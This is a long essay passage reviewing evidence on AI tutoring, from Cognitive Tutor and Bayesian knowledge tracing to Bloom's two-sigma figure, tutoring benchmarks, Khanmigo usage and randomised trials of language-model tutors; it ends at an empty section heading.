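Suppose a pupil is solving $3x + 5 = 20$ and writes $3x = 25$ as her first step. A drill program would wait for her final answer and mark it wrong. Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, checks each step as she enters it. Its domain model holds rules for solving equations, and one of them, subtracting 5 from both sides, gives $3x = 15$. It also holds common mistakes as faulty rules. One of these, adding 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, gives $3x = 25$, which is what she wrote.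 The program can then show a hint about that likely mistake. If she asks for more help, the hints get more specific until the last one tells her what to write.

Such a program understands the content in a limited sense. It can solve any equation that its rules cover and follow a pupil who takes the steps in an unusual order. But if she asks why she can subtract the same number from both sides, it can only show her an explanation that somebody wrote in advance, if there is one.

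People also have to write the rules. Developers' published estimates ran to 200 hours or more of expert work for each hour of teaching. At that rate, a 150-hour algebra course takes 30,000 hours, or fifteen years of one person's working time. If a million pupils use the course, that comes to less than two minutes of work per pupil. But very little of the work carries over to history or chemistry, which is probably the main reason the best-known systems taught mathematics and a few other subjects with clear rules.

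Squirrel Ai, a Chinese company, uses this approach on an unusually large scale. It works with teachers to split each subject into thousands of "knowledge points", tests which ones a pupil is missing, and selects lessons to match. The company has over 24 million registered students, according to the World Economic Forum's *This AI tutor could make humans 10 times smarter, its creator says*. The article gives only weak evidence that the system works. It reports that pupils at a village school had better grades and more confidence after a month, but mentions no comparison group, and the "10 times" claim comes from the company's founder.

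### How a system estimates what a pupil knows

The best-known student model is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon described in *Knowledge Tracing* (1995). It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and it uses four numbers for each skill:

- the *prior*, $P(L)$, is the chance that she knows the skill before she answers, say 0.40;
- the *slip* rate, $S$, is the chance that she gets a question wrong although she knows the skill, say 0.10;
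- the *guess* rate, $G$, is the chance that she gets it right although she doesn't, say 0.20;
- the *learning* rate, $T$, is the chance that she picks up the skill from one exercise, say 0.15.

If she answers correctly, the system raises its estimate using Bayes' rule:

$$P(L \mid \text{right}) = \frac{P(L)(1-S)}{P(L)(1-S) + (1-P(L))\,G}$$

Of 100 such pupils, 40 know the skill, and 36 of those answer correctly. The other 60 don't know it, but 12 of them guess correctly. So 36 of the 48 correct answers, or 75%, come from pupils who know the skill.

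She may also have learned something from the exercise, so the system adds a share of the remaining doubt:

$$P(L_{\text{next}}) = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + \bigl(1 - P(L \mid \text{answer})\bigr)\,T$$

This gives $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.15$, or about 0.79.

Suppose she gets the next question wrong. The system then uses the matching formula for wrong answers:

$$P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{P(L)\,S}{P(L)\,S + (1-P(L))(1-G)}$$

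The estimate falls from 0.79 to 0.32, and the learning step brings it back up to 0.42. She is almost where she started.

Systems often move a pupil on to the next skill once the estimate reaches 0.95. She would have just reached that level if she had got the second question right, but she got it wrong and now needs two more right answers in a row. The result depends heavily on the four numbers. For example, if the questions offer only two choices, the guess rate is 0.50 and her first right answer raises the estimate to only 0.61.

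The method needs no understanding of language and very little data about each pupil. But the standard version assumes that pupils never forget, and it uses the same learning rate for everyone. In a 2013 paper that Russell cites, Michael Yudelson, Kenneth Koedinger and Geoffrey Gordon found that giving each pupil a separate learning rate improved the predictions more than giving each a separate prior.

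Russell's claim that software could already keep track of what pupils know is fair for skills like solving linear equations, where every answer is clearly right or wrong, but much less convincing for writing an essay on the causes of the First World War. Knowledge tracing also can't distinguish wrong answers caused by confusion from those caused by boredom.

### Bloom and the human yardstick

Researchers who want a tutoring system to match a good human tutor need to know how much human tutors achieve. For decades, many used a figure from the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. In *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), he reported that the average pupil with a tutor scored two standard deviations (sigmas) above the average pupil in an ordinary class. Bloom challenged researchers to find a way of teaching groups that worked as well as tutoring, because no society could afford a tutor for every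 child.

The figure came from experiments by two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They taught probability or map-making to fourth, fifth and eighth graders for about three weeks. Some children were in ordinary classes of about thirty. Others were in classes of the same size that used "mastery learning", in which pupils take regular short tests and then go back over what they got wrong. The rest were tutored using mastery learning, alone or in groups of up to three.

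Mastery learning produced an effect of about one standard deviation without tutors, so the tutors added at most the other half of Bloom's two sigmas. Even that half is doubtful, because the tutored children had to score 90% on the short tests before moving on, while the mastery classes needed only 80%. The lessons were also brief, the topics were new to the children, and the final tests covered exactly what they had just studied, all of which tend to produce large effects.

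Later estimates are far lower. In *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011), the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed the experiments and found that pupils with a human tutor did 0.79 standard deviations better than pupils who studied the same material without a tutor. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan, combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring programmes and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. That is still a very good result by the standards of education research, and it may underestimate what an excellent private tutor can do, because the programmes often used volunteers or teaching assistants.

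To match human tutors, a machine therefore has to achieve much less than Bloom's figure suggests. This strengthens the argument that capable teaching systems come first, but it also makes those systems less impressive.

### Trials of tutoring systems before language models

VanLehn's most surprising result was that software checking each step of a pupil's work, as Cognitive Tutor does, had an average effect of 0.76, almost the same as that of human tutors. The effect was 0.31 for software that checked only the final answer.

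He also looked at systems that worked in smaller units than a step, often by discussing the reasoning behind each step with the pupil in typed sentences. If a lack of conversation held tutoring software back, these systems should have done best, but their average effect was only 0.40. VanLehn suggests that once pupils know which step is wrong, they can usually work out the rest, so further discussion adds little. The early dialogue systems may have been poor at dialogue, but human tutors are good at it and they hardly did better than the step-checking programs either. For raising scores in a well-defined subject, conversation seems to matter less than Russell and Suppes thought.

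Those results came mostly from small experiments. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher, in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), reviewed fifty evaluations and found a median effect of 0.66, enough to move an average pupil to about the 75th percentile. The average effect was 0.73 on tests that the researchers or teachers had written for the study, but only 0.13 on standardised tests, which would move an average pupil to the 55th percentile.

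This gap probably arises partly from the test and partly from the teaching. A standardised test covers a whole year's work, so a program that taught three weeks of it very well would barely change the score. But pupils may also have learned to do the program's own kind of exercise and little else.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran the best test of a full course, described in John Pane and colleagues' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2014). RAND recruited 147 schools in seven states, paired similar schools, and randomly chose one of each pair to use the Cognitive Tutor course. Pupils were supposed to spend about two days a week on the software and three with a teacher and textbook. In the first year the course made no measurable difference. In the second, high-school pupils who took it scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on an algebra exam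 than those in the comparison schools, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but too imprecise to rule out chance.

RAND tested the software with ordinary schools and teachers, using an exam that the software's developers hadn't written, so 0.20 is a better guide to its practical value than 0.76. The delay until the second year suggests that schools had to learn how to use it. The trial can't show what the software would have done alone, because a teacher still taught most of the course.

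A trial in Delhi had larger effects. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian, in *Disrupting Education?* (2019), studied after-school centres that used Mindspark, an Indian program that adjusts to each pupil's level. They offered free places by lottery to 619 pupils from government schools. Each session had 45 minutes of software and 45 minutes with a teaching assistant in a small group. After four and a half months, the lottery winners were ahead by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi, although on average they had attended only just over half of the sessions.

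The winners also got extra hours of teaching and help from an assistant, so we can't assume the software caused all of their gains. But the researchers note that another after-school programme in Delhi, with group teaching and no software, had produced no gain. They explain the difference convincingly by the fact that the average sixth-grader in their sample was about two and a half years behind in mathematics, but schools still taught the sixth-grade syllabus. Mindspark gave these children work they could do. A narrow system can therefore easily teach better than a classroom when most of the class can't follow the lesson.

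The Global Learning XPRIZE tested teaching software with almost no involvement from teachers. Its organisers gave tablets to about 2,700 children in remote villages in Tanzania, each with software from one of five finalists. Most of the children had never been to school, and over 90% couldn't read a word of Swahili. After fifteen months, the organisers announced that the share who couldn't read a word had halved. Kitkit School and onebillion shared the main prize. Russell concluded that the competition's goal had "largely been achieved".

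That is too generous, since nearly half of the children still couldn't read one word, but it is remarkable that so many learned to read at all without a school. *Africa emerges as the hotbed for edtech* (Hume-Ferkatadji, 2023) provides some further support. It reports that randomised evaluations of two tablet programs in a Tanzanian refugee camp found significant gains in mathematics and literacy.

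These trials support the most modest form of the argument, that narrow systems could raise scores in arithmetic, algebra and early reading well before anyone had built human-level AI. None of the trials showed software taking pupils through a whole course as well as a good human tutor. Cognitive Tutor came closest, but it had a teacher three days out of five.

### Russell's forecast for the end of the decade

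In July 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Russell told the Guardian that "maybe by the end of this decade" it should be possible to deliver "a pretty high quality of education to every child in the world", according to Fox News. He thought personalised chatbots could cover most material up to the end of high school.

He gave his reasons that autumn in an interview with the *UNESCO Courier*, the magazine that published Hume-Ferkatadji's article. He said large language models had partly dealt with both of the old problems, because they could hold a coherent conversation in quite a few languages and were fairly reliable on content. Developers should be able to build a tutor for most school subjects with "a reasonable amount of effort", he said. He added that this wasn't really general intelligence, and that its effects would be small compared with those of AGI. The interview is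 the clearest evidence that he still expected good teaching systems to come first, though he gave no date for AGI.

Part of his case rested on human tutors. He told the Guardian that studies had found one-to-one teaching two or three times as effective as a classroom. According to District Administration, a magazine for school leaders, he also noted that Oxford and Cambridge rely on tutors and that there aren't enough adults to give every child one. The "two or three times" may be a loose version of Bloom's two sigmas, but that is an effect size, which doesn't measure how fast pupils learn.

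Russell does seem to have meant speed. He told Fox News that he would accept a school district needing 25% more teachers if it could double the quality of education and get most children to college level by the age of 11 or 12. American children start school at about five and spend thirteen years there, so at double speed they would finish at about eleven and a half.

The evidence for doubling is weaker than it looks. Carolyn Hill and colleagues (2008) estimated that a typical year of high school raises mathematics scores on broad tests by only about 0.2 standard deviations. By that measure, pupils in the second year of RAND's study learned roughly twice as much as usual, but that ratio owes as much to how slowly scores rise in high school as to the software. A child would reach college level at twelve only if the doubling happened in every subject, every year, from the age of five. RAND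 found it in one course, in one of the two years, with clear evidence only in high schools.

Russell acknowledged how little anyone knew, telling the *Guardian*, "We haven't done the experiments." He added that children also need motivation and have to learn to work together. He told the *UNESCO Courier* that developers still had to teach AI tutors to help pupils find answers for themselves instead of always supplying them. This is close to the problem Suppes's colleague described in the 1960s, and better language skills don't automatically solve it.

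Russell expected the main bottleneck to be adapting tutors to each language and culture. He thought governments might have to pay, perhaps out of foreign aid, because the technology industry had never found education very attractive. Access may be just as serious an obstacle to reaching "every child in the world" by 2030. In sub-Saharan Africa, where Russell's forecast would matter most, 89% of learners had no computer at home in 2023 and 82% had no home internet connection, according to UNESCO figures that Hume-Ferkatadji cites. A child would still need a phone to use an AI tutor, though not a computer, and the tutor would use much less bandwidth than a video call.

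## The case that good teaching needs general intelligence or a human teacher

The argument that capable AI teachers will arrive before human-level AI assumes that teaching is a limited task. A critic can reply that dealing with real pupils takes nearly all the abilities that make up general intelligence, so good AI teachers will arrive at about the same time as human-level AI. Another critic might say that most pupils need reasons to work rather than more explanations, and that these reasons usually come from other people. If so, even human-level AI might not be enough.

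### Why a fractions tutor may need to know about more than fractions

Suppose a ten-year-old writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. She may have been in a hurry, or she may think of a fraction as two separate whole numbers and so add the tops and the bottoms. Or she may be thinking about football. If she scored one penalty out of two last week and one out of three today, she has scored two out of five. A tutor who just repeats the rule about common denominators won't help her much in that case. He has to see why her method works for penalties and fails for slices of cake.

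Students can misunderstand a limited curriculum in an unlimited number of ways. A mistake can come from the everyday meaning of a word or from a trick that an older brother half explained. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) argue in *Turning Errors into Successes* that having to anticipate every such mistake held tutoring software back for forty years.

A language model doesn't need a list of possible mistakes, but it still has to work out what the pupil is thinking, often from a reply of one or two words. As Asher and colleagues explain, its hints must be specific enough to help without giving away the answer, and it must change its approach when she gets stuck or annoyed. If it misjudges her, it may replace a question she can't answer with several more she can't answer. Each reply depends on the previous diagnosis, so an early wrong guess can spoil the rest of the lesson.

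Doctors, managers and negotiators also have to work out what someone believes from a few ambiguous clues and then decide what to say. If a machine could do this reliably with any child, it could probably do most office jobs. But people could once have made a similar argument about translation, since a translator has to understand the text. Machines nevertheless learned to translate well while they were still bad at most other work.

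### What benchmarks of tutoring skill measure

Benchmarks give some evidence about how well current models do this. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), in *TutorBench*, present 1,490 tutoring problems from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. The problems cover six subjects, including physics and calculus, at high-school level, and more than half include images such as a pupil's handwritten work. In each problem, the model has to do one of these:

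- explain a point again to a pupil whose follow-up question shows what confused her;
- find the mistakes in a pupil's solution, classify them and give feedback;
- write a hint for a pupil who is stuck, without revealing the answer.

Subject experts wrote between 3 and 39 pass-or-fail criteria for each problem. The critical ones are worth 5 points and the others 1. Some count as −5, for instance if a reply gives away the answer when the pupil needed a hint. The score is

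$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of the criteria that apply to the reply}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

Suppose a problem has three criteria worth 5 points each, two worth 1 point each, and a 5-point penalty for giving away the answer. A reply that meets two of the large criteria and both small ones gets 12 points out of 17, or 71%. If it also gives away the answer, it gets 7 points, or 41%.

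An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, does the marking. On 250 problems that experts also marked, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, which is unusually good. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that on another benchmark, an AI judge's ratings of tutoring replies correlated poorly, and often negatively, with people's.

When Scale AI published the benchmark in October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 55.7%. In late November 2026 the results table, Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, had Meta's Muse Spark in first place with 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in second with 56.6%. It did not yet include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. Apart from Muse Spark, newer models have improved surprisingly little:

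| Company | 2025 model | Score | 2026 model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 55.3% | GPT-5.4 Pro | 56.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 49.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 53.7% |

The same companies' models improved greatly at other work over this period. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6 can complete software tasks about four times as long as GPT-5 can, yet it scores slightly lower on tutoring. *MathTutorBench* (2025), which compares models' replies with those of expert and novice teachers, similarly found that models good at solving mathematics problems weren't necessarily good at teaching. Specialising a model in one seemed to make it somewhat worse at the other.

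These results are evidence against the idea that good tutoring comes automatically with general ability. They also make it less likely that tutoring requires much more general ability, because Muse Spark scored 12 points higher than models that are not obviously less intelligent. The other models may lack training aimed at tutoring or something close to it. However, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, so it would be useful to see the same lead on an independent benchmark.

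Scale AI kept only problems on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%, so a score of 55% doesn't mean a model mishandles nearly half of ordinary questions. The table also has no score for human tutors, and an experienced one might well miss many of the criteria.

Scale Labs reports that the models did worst at offering alternative solutions, examples and analogies, meeting only 37% of the criteria, compared with 53% for recognising which of a pupil's steps were right or wrong. Most of these models could produce an analogy if asked, but they seem to lack the judgement to offer one when a pupil needs it. Critics say that kind of judgement takes general intelligence.

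Each TutorBench problem also tests only one reply, although much of the difficulty of tutoring comes from sustaining it through a whole conversation. In *MathTutorBench*, tutoring became harder in longer conversations, where simple ways of questioning a pupil stopped working. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the tutor asks the pupil what she wants to do next when it should set a practice problem. Factual errors made up only 4.8% of the failures it classified, so mathematical mistakes are no longer the main problem.

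In everyday use, AI models rarely try to guide students. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, classified 14,637 replies that AI models gave to 203 students on a university course. More than 95% explained the material or solved the problem outright. However, the amount of help in the replies added little to predictions of the students' exam results once Lee and Park accounted for earlier grades and how the students behaved in the conversations. So it isn't clear that these students would have learned more from a tutor that asked them questions.

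This is a general weakness of the benchmarks. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, found that researchers often judge the quality of a tutor's teaching but much less often measure whether people learn from it. The benchmarks show that current models are uneven tutors, but not how good a tutor has to be for people to learn from it.

### Why pupils may ignore a better tutor

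A fourteen-year-old may work at algebra because her teacher will notice if she stops, or because her friends are doing it. A more capable machine can explain it better, but only if she wants an explanation. Sal Khan, founder of the online learning nonprofit Khan Academy, compares its AI tutor to a teacher who sits at the back of the classroom and waits for pupils to come over. "Some will; most won't," he said in Chalkbeat's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* (2026).

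Educational software had this problem long before language models. *The 5 Percent Problem*, a 2024 Education Next article by the education adviser Laurence Holt, describes a study by Khan Academy's researchers. They found an effect size of 0.26 for pupils who used its mathematics exercises for at least 30 minutes a week, as recommended, but only 4.7% of the pupils in the study did so. If the others gained nothing, the average effect across all pupils was about 0.01. Even the 0.26 may be too high, because pupils who practise every week are probably keener than the rest and might have done just as well with pencil and paper.

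Holt puts only part of the blame on the pupils. A Harvard study of DreamBox, a similar program, found that use depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences. Some programs also seem to suit pupils who are already doing well. When one program asked a seventh-grader to "isolate the variable", a researcher watched her click on each possible answer in turn. She didn't really understand the question, and the program gave her no way to look up "isolate". Another program treated its explanatory videos as hints and took points off pupils who watched them, so few did.

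A language model could explain "isolate" in a second, if the pupil asked. In 2023 Khan Academy launched Khanmigo, a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* counted over 108 million messages and other interactions between pupils and Khanmigo by spring 2026, but reported that only around 15% of pupils with access engaged with it.

The best evidence on how pupils use Khanmigo comes from *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions in small groups. In randomly chosen grades, they spent these sessions practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away and a teacher in the room. This removed most of the usual reasons for not using software, such as having no time or no computer.

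Of the pupils, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once. But the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the sessions where she made a mistake. Most messages were answers of a word or two, or clicks on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement is what limits AI tutoring in these schools.

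In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan attributed the low use to pupils' reluctance to seek help and to an interface that waited for them, rather than to any limit on what Khanmigo could do. The trial offers a small test of the interface explanation. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself shortly after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to Khanmigo. But an open window is much more passive than a tutor that brings up a mistake the pupil has just made, and Khan Academy didn't give school districts a version that does more of this until after the trial.

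Pupils have used other programs even less. According to LA School Report, researchers at a Stanford centre found that pupils who were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor spent about two minutes in one district and about five in another.

A pupil has to understand something before she can ask an AI tutor a useful question. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told Chalkbeat, "Students aren't great at asking questions well." Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana, tried Khanmigo with her classes and stopped using it. Her pupils found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. A few of her most advanced pupils have used AI to learn new topics, but as far as she can tell, more use it to find answers. Her district's superintendent is more positive and says pupils have become much better at asking Khanmigo questions.

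Dan Meyer, a mathematics educator, wrote in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors* that the dream of software that tutors as well as people had died. Khan replied in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that he had been talking about the first version, and that it had behaved like a human tutor for the pupils who engaged with it. Both could be right, because a tutor can work well for the pupils who talk to it and still not be much use to a school where most pupils don't.

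Even better models may lack a human teacher's influence over students. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how well 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, can support students with challenging behaviours. A model could do very well on the test and still have no influence over a boy who has closed his laptop. A teacher in the classroom can walk over to him, and he knows he will have to face her again tomorrow.

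### Russell's remarks on people and education

Russell's remarks support both sides. In a 2022 interview, Pomeroy's *The promises and perils of AI*, he said that people keep an advantage in interpersonal professions, which seems to favour human teachers. But he added that people mostly don't know how to use that advantage. Parents pay a babysitter $5 an hour and a surgeon $5,000, he said, because the surgeon knows how to fix a broken leg and the babysitter doesn't really know how to look after a child. He said "we know so little" about how to educate an individual child with her own personality.

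He wanted a new science of how to improve other people's lives, and expected it to take a long time. If nobody knows what makes teaching good, programmers can't write it down as rules. A language model can learn from examples instead, but its developers still have to decide which examples are good. They can check a proof in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a lesson worked.

Yet Russell also named the tutoring of young children among the world's unmet needs, and said machines might meet some of those needs. In May 2023 he told CNN that general-purpose AI could bring "much better education", along with better health care and new forms of art. His example of a benefit that might come before general-purpose AI was self-driving cars. He probably meant that general-purpose AI would improve education further, not that better education had to wait for it, because two months later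 he gave his much more optimistic forecast for schooling by the end of the decade.

In the CNN interview, he also worried about motivation, asking how anyone could get students to learn to write essays when ChatGPT can write one in two seconds. A better AI tutor would make this problem worse in one respect, since the same model could do more of the pupil's homework.

### What a limited tutor can do with an adult's help

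A machine may not need all the abilities of a brilliant tutor, because ordinary human tutors don't use them all either. In his review of tutoring experiments, VanLehn noted that human tutors rarely know what misconceptions their pupils have. They usually know which skills a pupil hasn't mastered yet, and that seems to be enough for most purposes.

Developers can also make the task easier by giving the machine the answer. Asher and colleagues had 400 adults write equations for problems about fences. For some of them, a chatbot stepped in after each mistake and asked questions to help them correct it. The chatbot ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, and had the right equation and a written explanation to work from. These people corrected 64% of their mistakes. They found the session more interesting and less frustrating than people who got other kinds of feedback did, although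 it took nearly twice as long. The researchers had expected the extra questions to make learning feel more burdensome.

This suggests that some of the trouble with motivation comes from designing tutors to wait for questions. But the experiment is weak evidence about schools, because the participants were adults who volunteered for a paid session of about twenty minutes. It didn't test whether a bored child would still answer a chatbot's questions months into the school year.

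A stronger reply is that software can help a child whose school has no mathematics teacher, even if it doesn't beat a good one. In Tanzania, some children who had never been to school learned to read with the XPRIZE tablets. Software is also cheaper. Oreopoulos and Low put the Tennessee program at about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. A school system could give 200 children the software for the $3,000 it might spend on one child's tutor.

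Offering software to everyone doesn't mean the children who most need it will use it. Oreopoulos and Low cite research showing that better-off families are more likely to take up optional educational resources, and that weaker pupils seem to learn less from each hour of practice on Khan Academy. Someone has to get these pupils to practise, but that person needn't be an expert in the subject.

*How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports a field experiment in India in which the researchers arranged support for schools that used Khan Academy. The support included protecting weekly practice time, supervising pupils, coordinating the exercises with their teachers and monitoring progress. Use rose from about 7 minutes a week to 47, and mathematics scores rose substantially. The researchers conclude that the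 main constraint is organisation, not the technology or the content.

Supervision doesn't always work as well. In Tennessee, it got pupils to practise more but not to talk much with the AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low describe a study in which human tutors encouraged American pupils to use a reading program. The pupils used it more, but their reading didn't improve. The adult may have to make sure that pupils learn from their mistakes, as well as keep them working. Software could do part of this. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which the most encouraging results came when AI help was part of a practice routine that kept pupils working on a skill until they had mastered it.

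Khan now describes much the same division of labour. In his reply to critics, he says Khanmigo can give immediate feedback while the teacher motivates a discouraged pupil or works with a small group. He told Chalkbeat that "our biggest lever is really investing in the human systems."

This makes the argument from access harder to make, because places with few teachers may also have few other adults who can supervise. A supervisor needs less training than a mathematics teacher and can look after more children, but there is still a limit to how many. At Yuanfudao, a Chinese education company, AI feedback reportedly lets one teacher serve up to 800 pupils a year instead of 150 (Guan, 2025, *Can 'AI Teachers' Address the Real Pain Points in Education?*). With 800 pupils, a teacher who works 2,000 hours a year has at most two and a half hours for each child, down from about thirteen.

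## What trials of AI tutors have found

Researchers have run several dozen trials of language-model tutors, which developers build by adding instructions, further training or course material to a general large language model. In some trials, pupils who used the AI learned noticeably more than similar pupils who didn't. In others, pupils did far better than their peers while they had the AI's help, but no better or even worse once it was removed.

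### Better practice and worse exams in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known warning about AI tutors, a trial in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute sessions, pupils practised mathematics problems with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that had guardrails and gave hints, or with no AI. They all then took an exam on the same material without AI.

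KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the guarded tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well in the exam as pupils without AI.

The 17% drop is from a low average score. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the exam results into effect sizes of −0.19 for the plain chatbot and −0.01 for the guarded tutor. Its figures imply that pupils without AI averaged about 31 marks out of 100, and pupils given the plain chatbot about 26.

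The guarded tutor only avoided the harm, though people often describe it as the success of this trial. Its pupils' practice scores more than doubled, but in six hours they learned no more than pupils who had no AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned. Pupils who think they have understood have little reason to change how they use the chatbot.

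The trial's main weakness is that it covered four sessions in one school. GPT-4 also made more mathematical mistakes in 2023 than current models do, so some of the damage may have come from its wrong answers.

### How a ready answer displaces learning

A pupil who solves an equation alone has to decide what to do at each step, and making those decisions is most of the practice. If a chatbot supplies the steps, she only has to read or copy them, whereas a hint helps her continue but leaves the next decision to her. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the Turkish paper, suggests that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

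Contractor and Reyes describe the same problem with a simple model of a student who has to learn about a topic and write an essay on it. Her reading effort $r$ and writing effort $w$ both add to her knowledge $K$. If she uses AI as a tutor, it raises what she learns from each unit of reading by $\tau$. With the other constants in the model set to 1,

$$K = (1+\tau)\,r + w$$

Effort lowers her payoff by $(r^2 + w^2)/2$. If she writes the essay herself, its quality is $w + K$, so wanting a good mark gives her an extra reason to read and write. She then chooses $r = 2(1+\tau)$ and $w = 3$. If the AI writes the essay, she no longer has that extra reason, and she chooses only $r = 1+\tau$ and $w = 1$.

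Without AI ($\tau = 0$), she ends up with 5 units of knowledge. Suppose AI makes her reading 50% more productive. She then gets 7.5 units if she still writes the essay, but only 3.25 if the AI writes it. If the AI writes the essay, it would have to make her reading twice as productive for her to learn as much as she would without AI.

Under the model, a plain chatbot can help people who use it well, and one did help students in Contractor and Reyes's own experiment. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. About half could use ordinary ChatGPT. A week later, without AI, those students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the rest on a test and wrote essays that graders rated 0.24 higher.

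These students probably did better than the Turkish pupils because most of them asked for explanations. Of those who used ChatGPT, 61% did this, 27% also had it do some of the work, and only 9% mainly had it write for them. In the first session, the 9% submitted better essays than students without AI, but their advantage had gone a week later. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because students chose how to use ChatGPT, and the keener ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The students also had more reason to learn than homework often provides, because they earned lottery tickets for correct test answers.

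Results from ordinary use are less encouraging. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes could have contributed. But the paper also cites three randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which AI help improved people's performance in mathematics and reading but made them less persistent and less successful on later tasks without it.

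### How developers build a guarded tutor

Bastani and colleagues built their guarded tutor by adding instructions to GPT-4. Teachers designed hints for the problems, and the tutor gave those hints instead of the solutions.

The Harvard physicist Gregory Kestin did something similar for a tutor called PS2 Pal. Its instructions were to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Kestin gave it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to KQED. So the AI could draw on an experienced teacher's knowledge of where students tend to go wrong, rather than working it all out from scratch.

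Google's Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini chatbot, is meant to work for any subject. It asks guiding questions and takes pupils through problems step by step, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments. NUMI, a mathematics program that Oreopoulos and colleagues tested in Tennessee, gives pupils structured AI help after a mistake. One version also requires three correct answers in a row before they move on.

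Developers can also train a model to hold back answers. Adak and colleagues describe an experiment with simulated pupils in which rewarding a tutor for immediate success on problems made it give away more solutions, while stricter teaching rules reduced the number of problems solved in the short term. A company that judges its tutor by how many exercises pupils finish could therefore inadvertently train it to teach badly.

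If withholding answers were all that mattered, guarded tutors would beat plain chatbots whenever researchers compared them. Four other trials in Contractor and Reyes's review give a mixed picture:

- At the Technical University of Munich, 275 programming students did a 90-minute exercise with a guarded tutor, plain ChatGPT or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more. The effects were −0.07 for the guarded tutor and −0.01 for ChatGPT.
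- In Berlin, 334 students read economics texts with or without an AI tutor. Unlimited access had an effect of 0.34. Making students read alone for ten minutes first reduced it to 0.13, which could have been chance.
- In Nottingham, 572 students spent about half an hour learning Esperanto. ChatGPT had an effect of 0.04 alone and −0.12 when students also got advice on using it to learn.
- Among 95 undergraduates studying construction engineering, an AI assistant had an effect of 0.09 alone and 0.86 when students also got a structured way of asking it questions.

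Guidance clearly helped only in the last of these. The results support the idea that giving ready answers can do harm, but they don't show that withholding answers is enough to make a tutor teach well.

One reason may be that hints take time. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested NUMI with over 6,000 middle-school pupils and compared AI help with the ordinary software. Pupils with AI help needed fewer attempts to correct a mistake, but they spent longer on each question where they got help and attempted fewer questions overall. In a test one week later, the best results were small, marginally significant gains, mostly on material the pupils had practised. The pupils with AI help seem to have learned more from each mistake but practised less.

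The form of the help may also matter. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied a university mathematics course that offered both a chatbot and a tool that commented on students' own proofs. They suggest that chat alone may not reliably prepare students for independent tests. The comments on proofs had no detectable negative association with learning, but this isn't evidence that they helped.

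### An AI tutor against a good physics class

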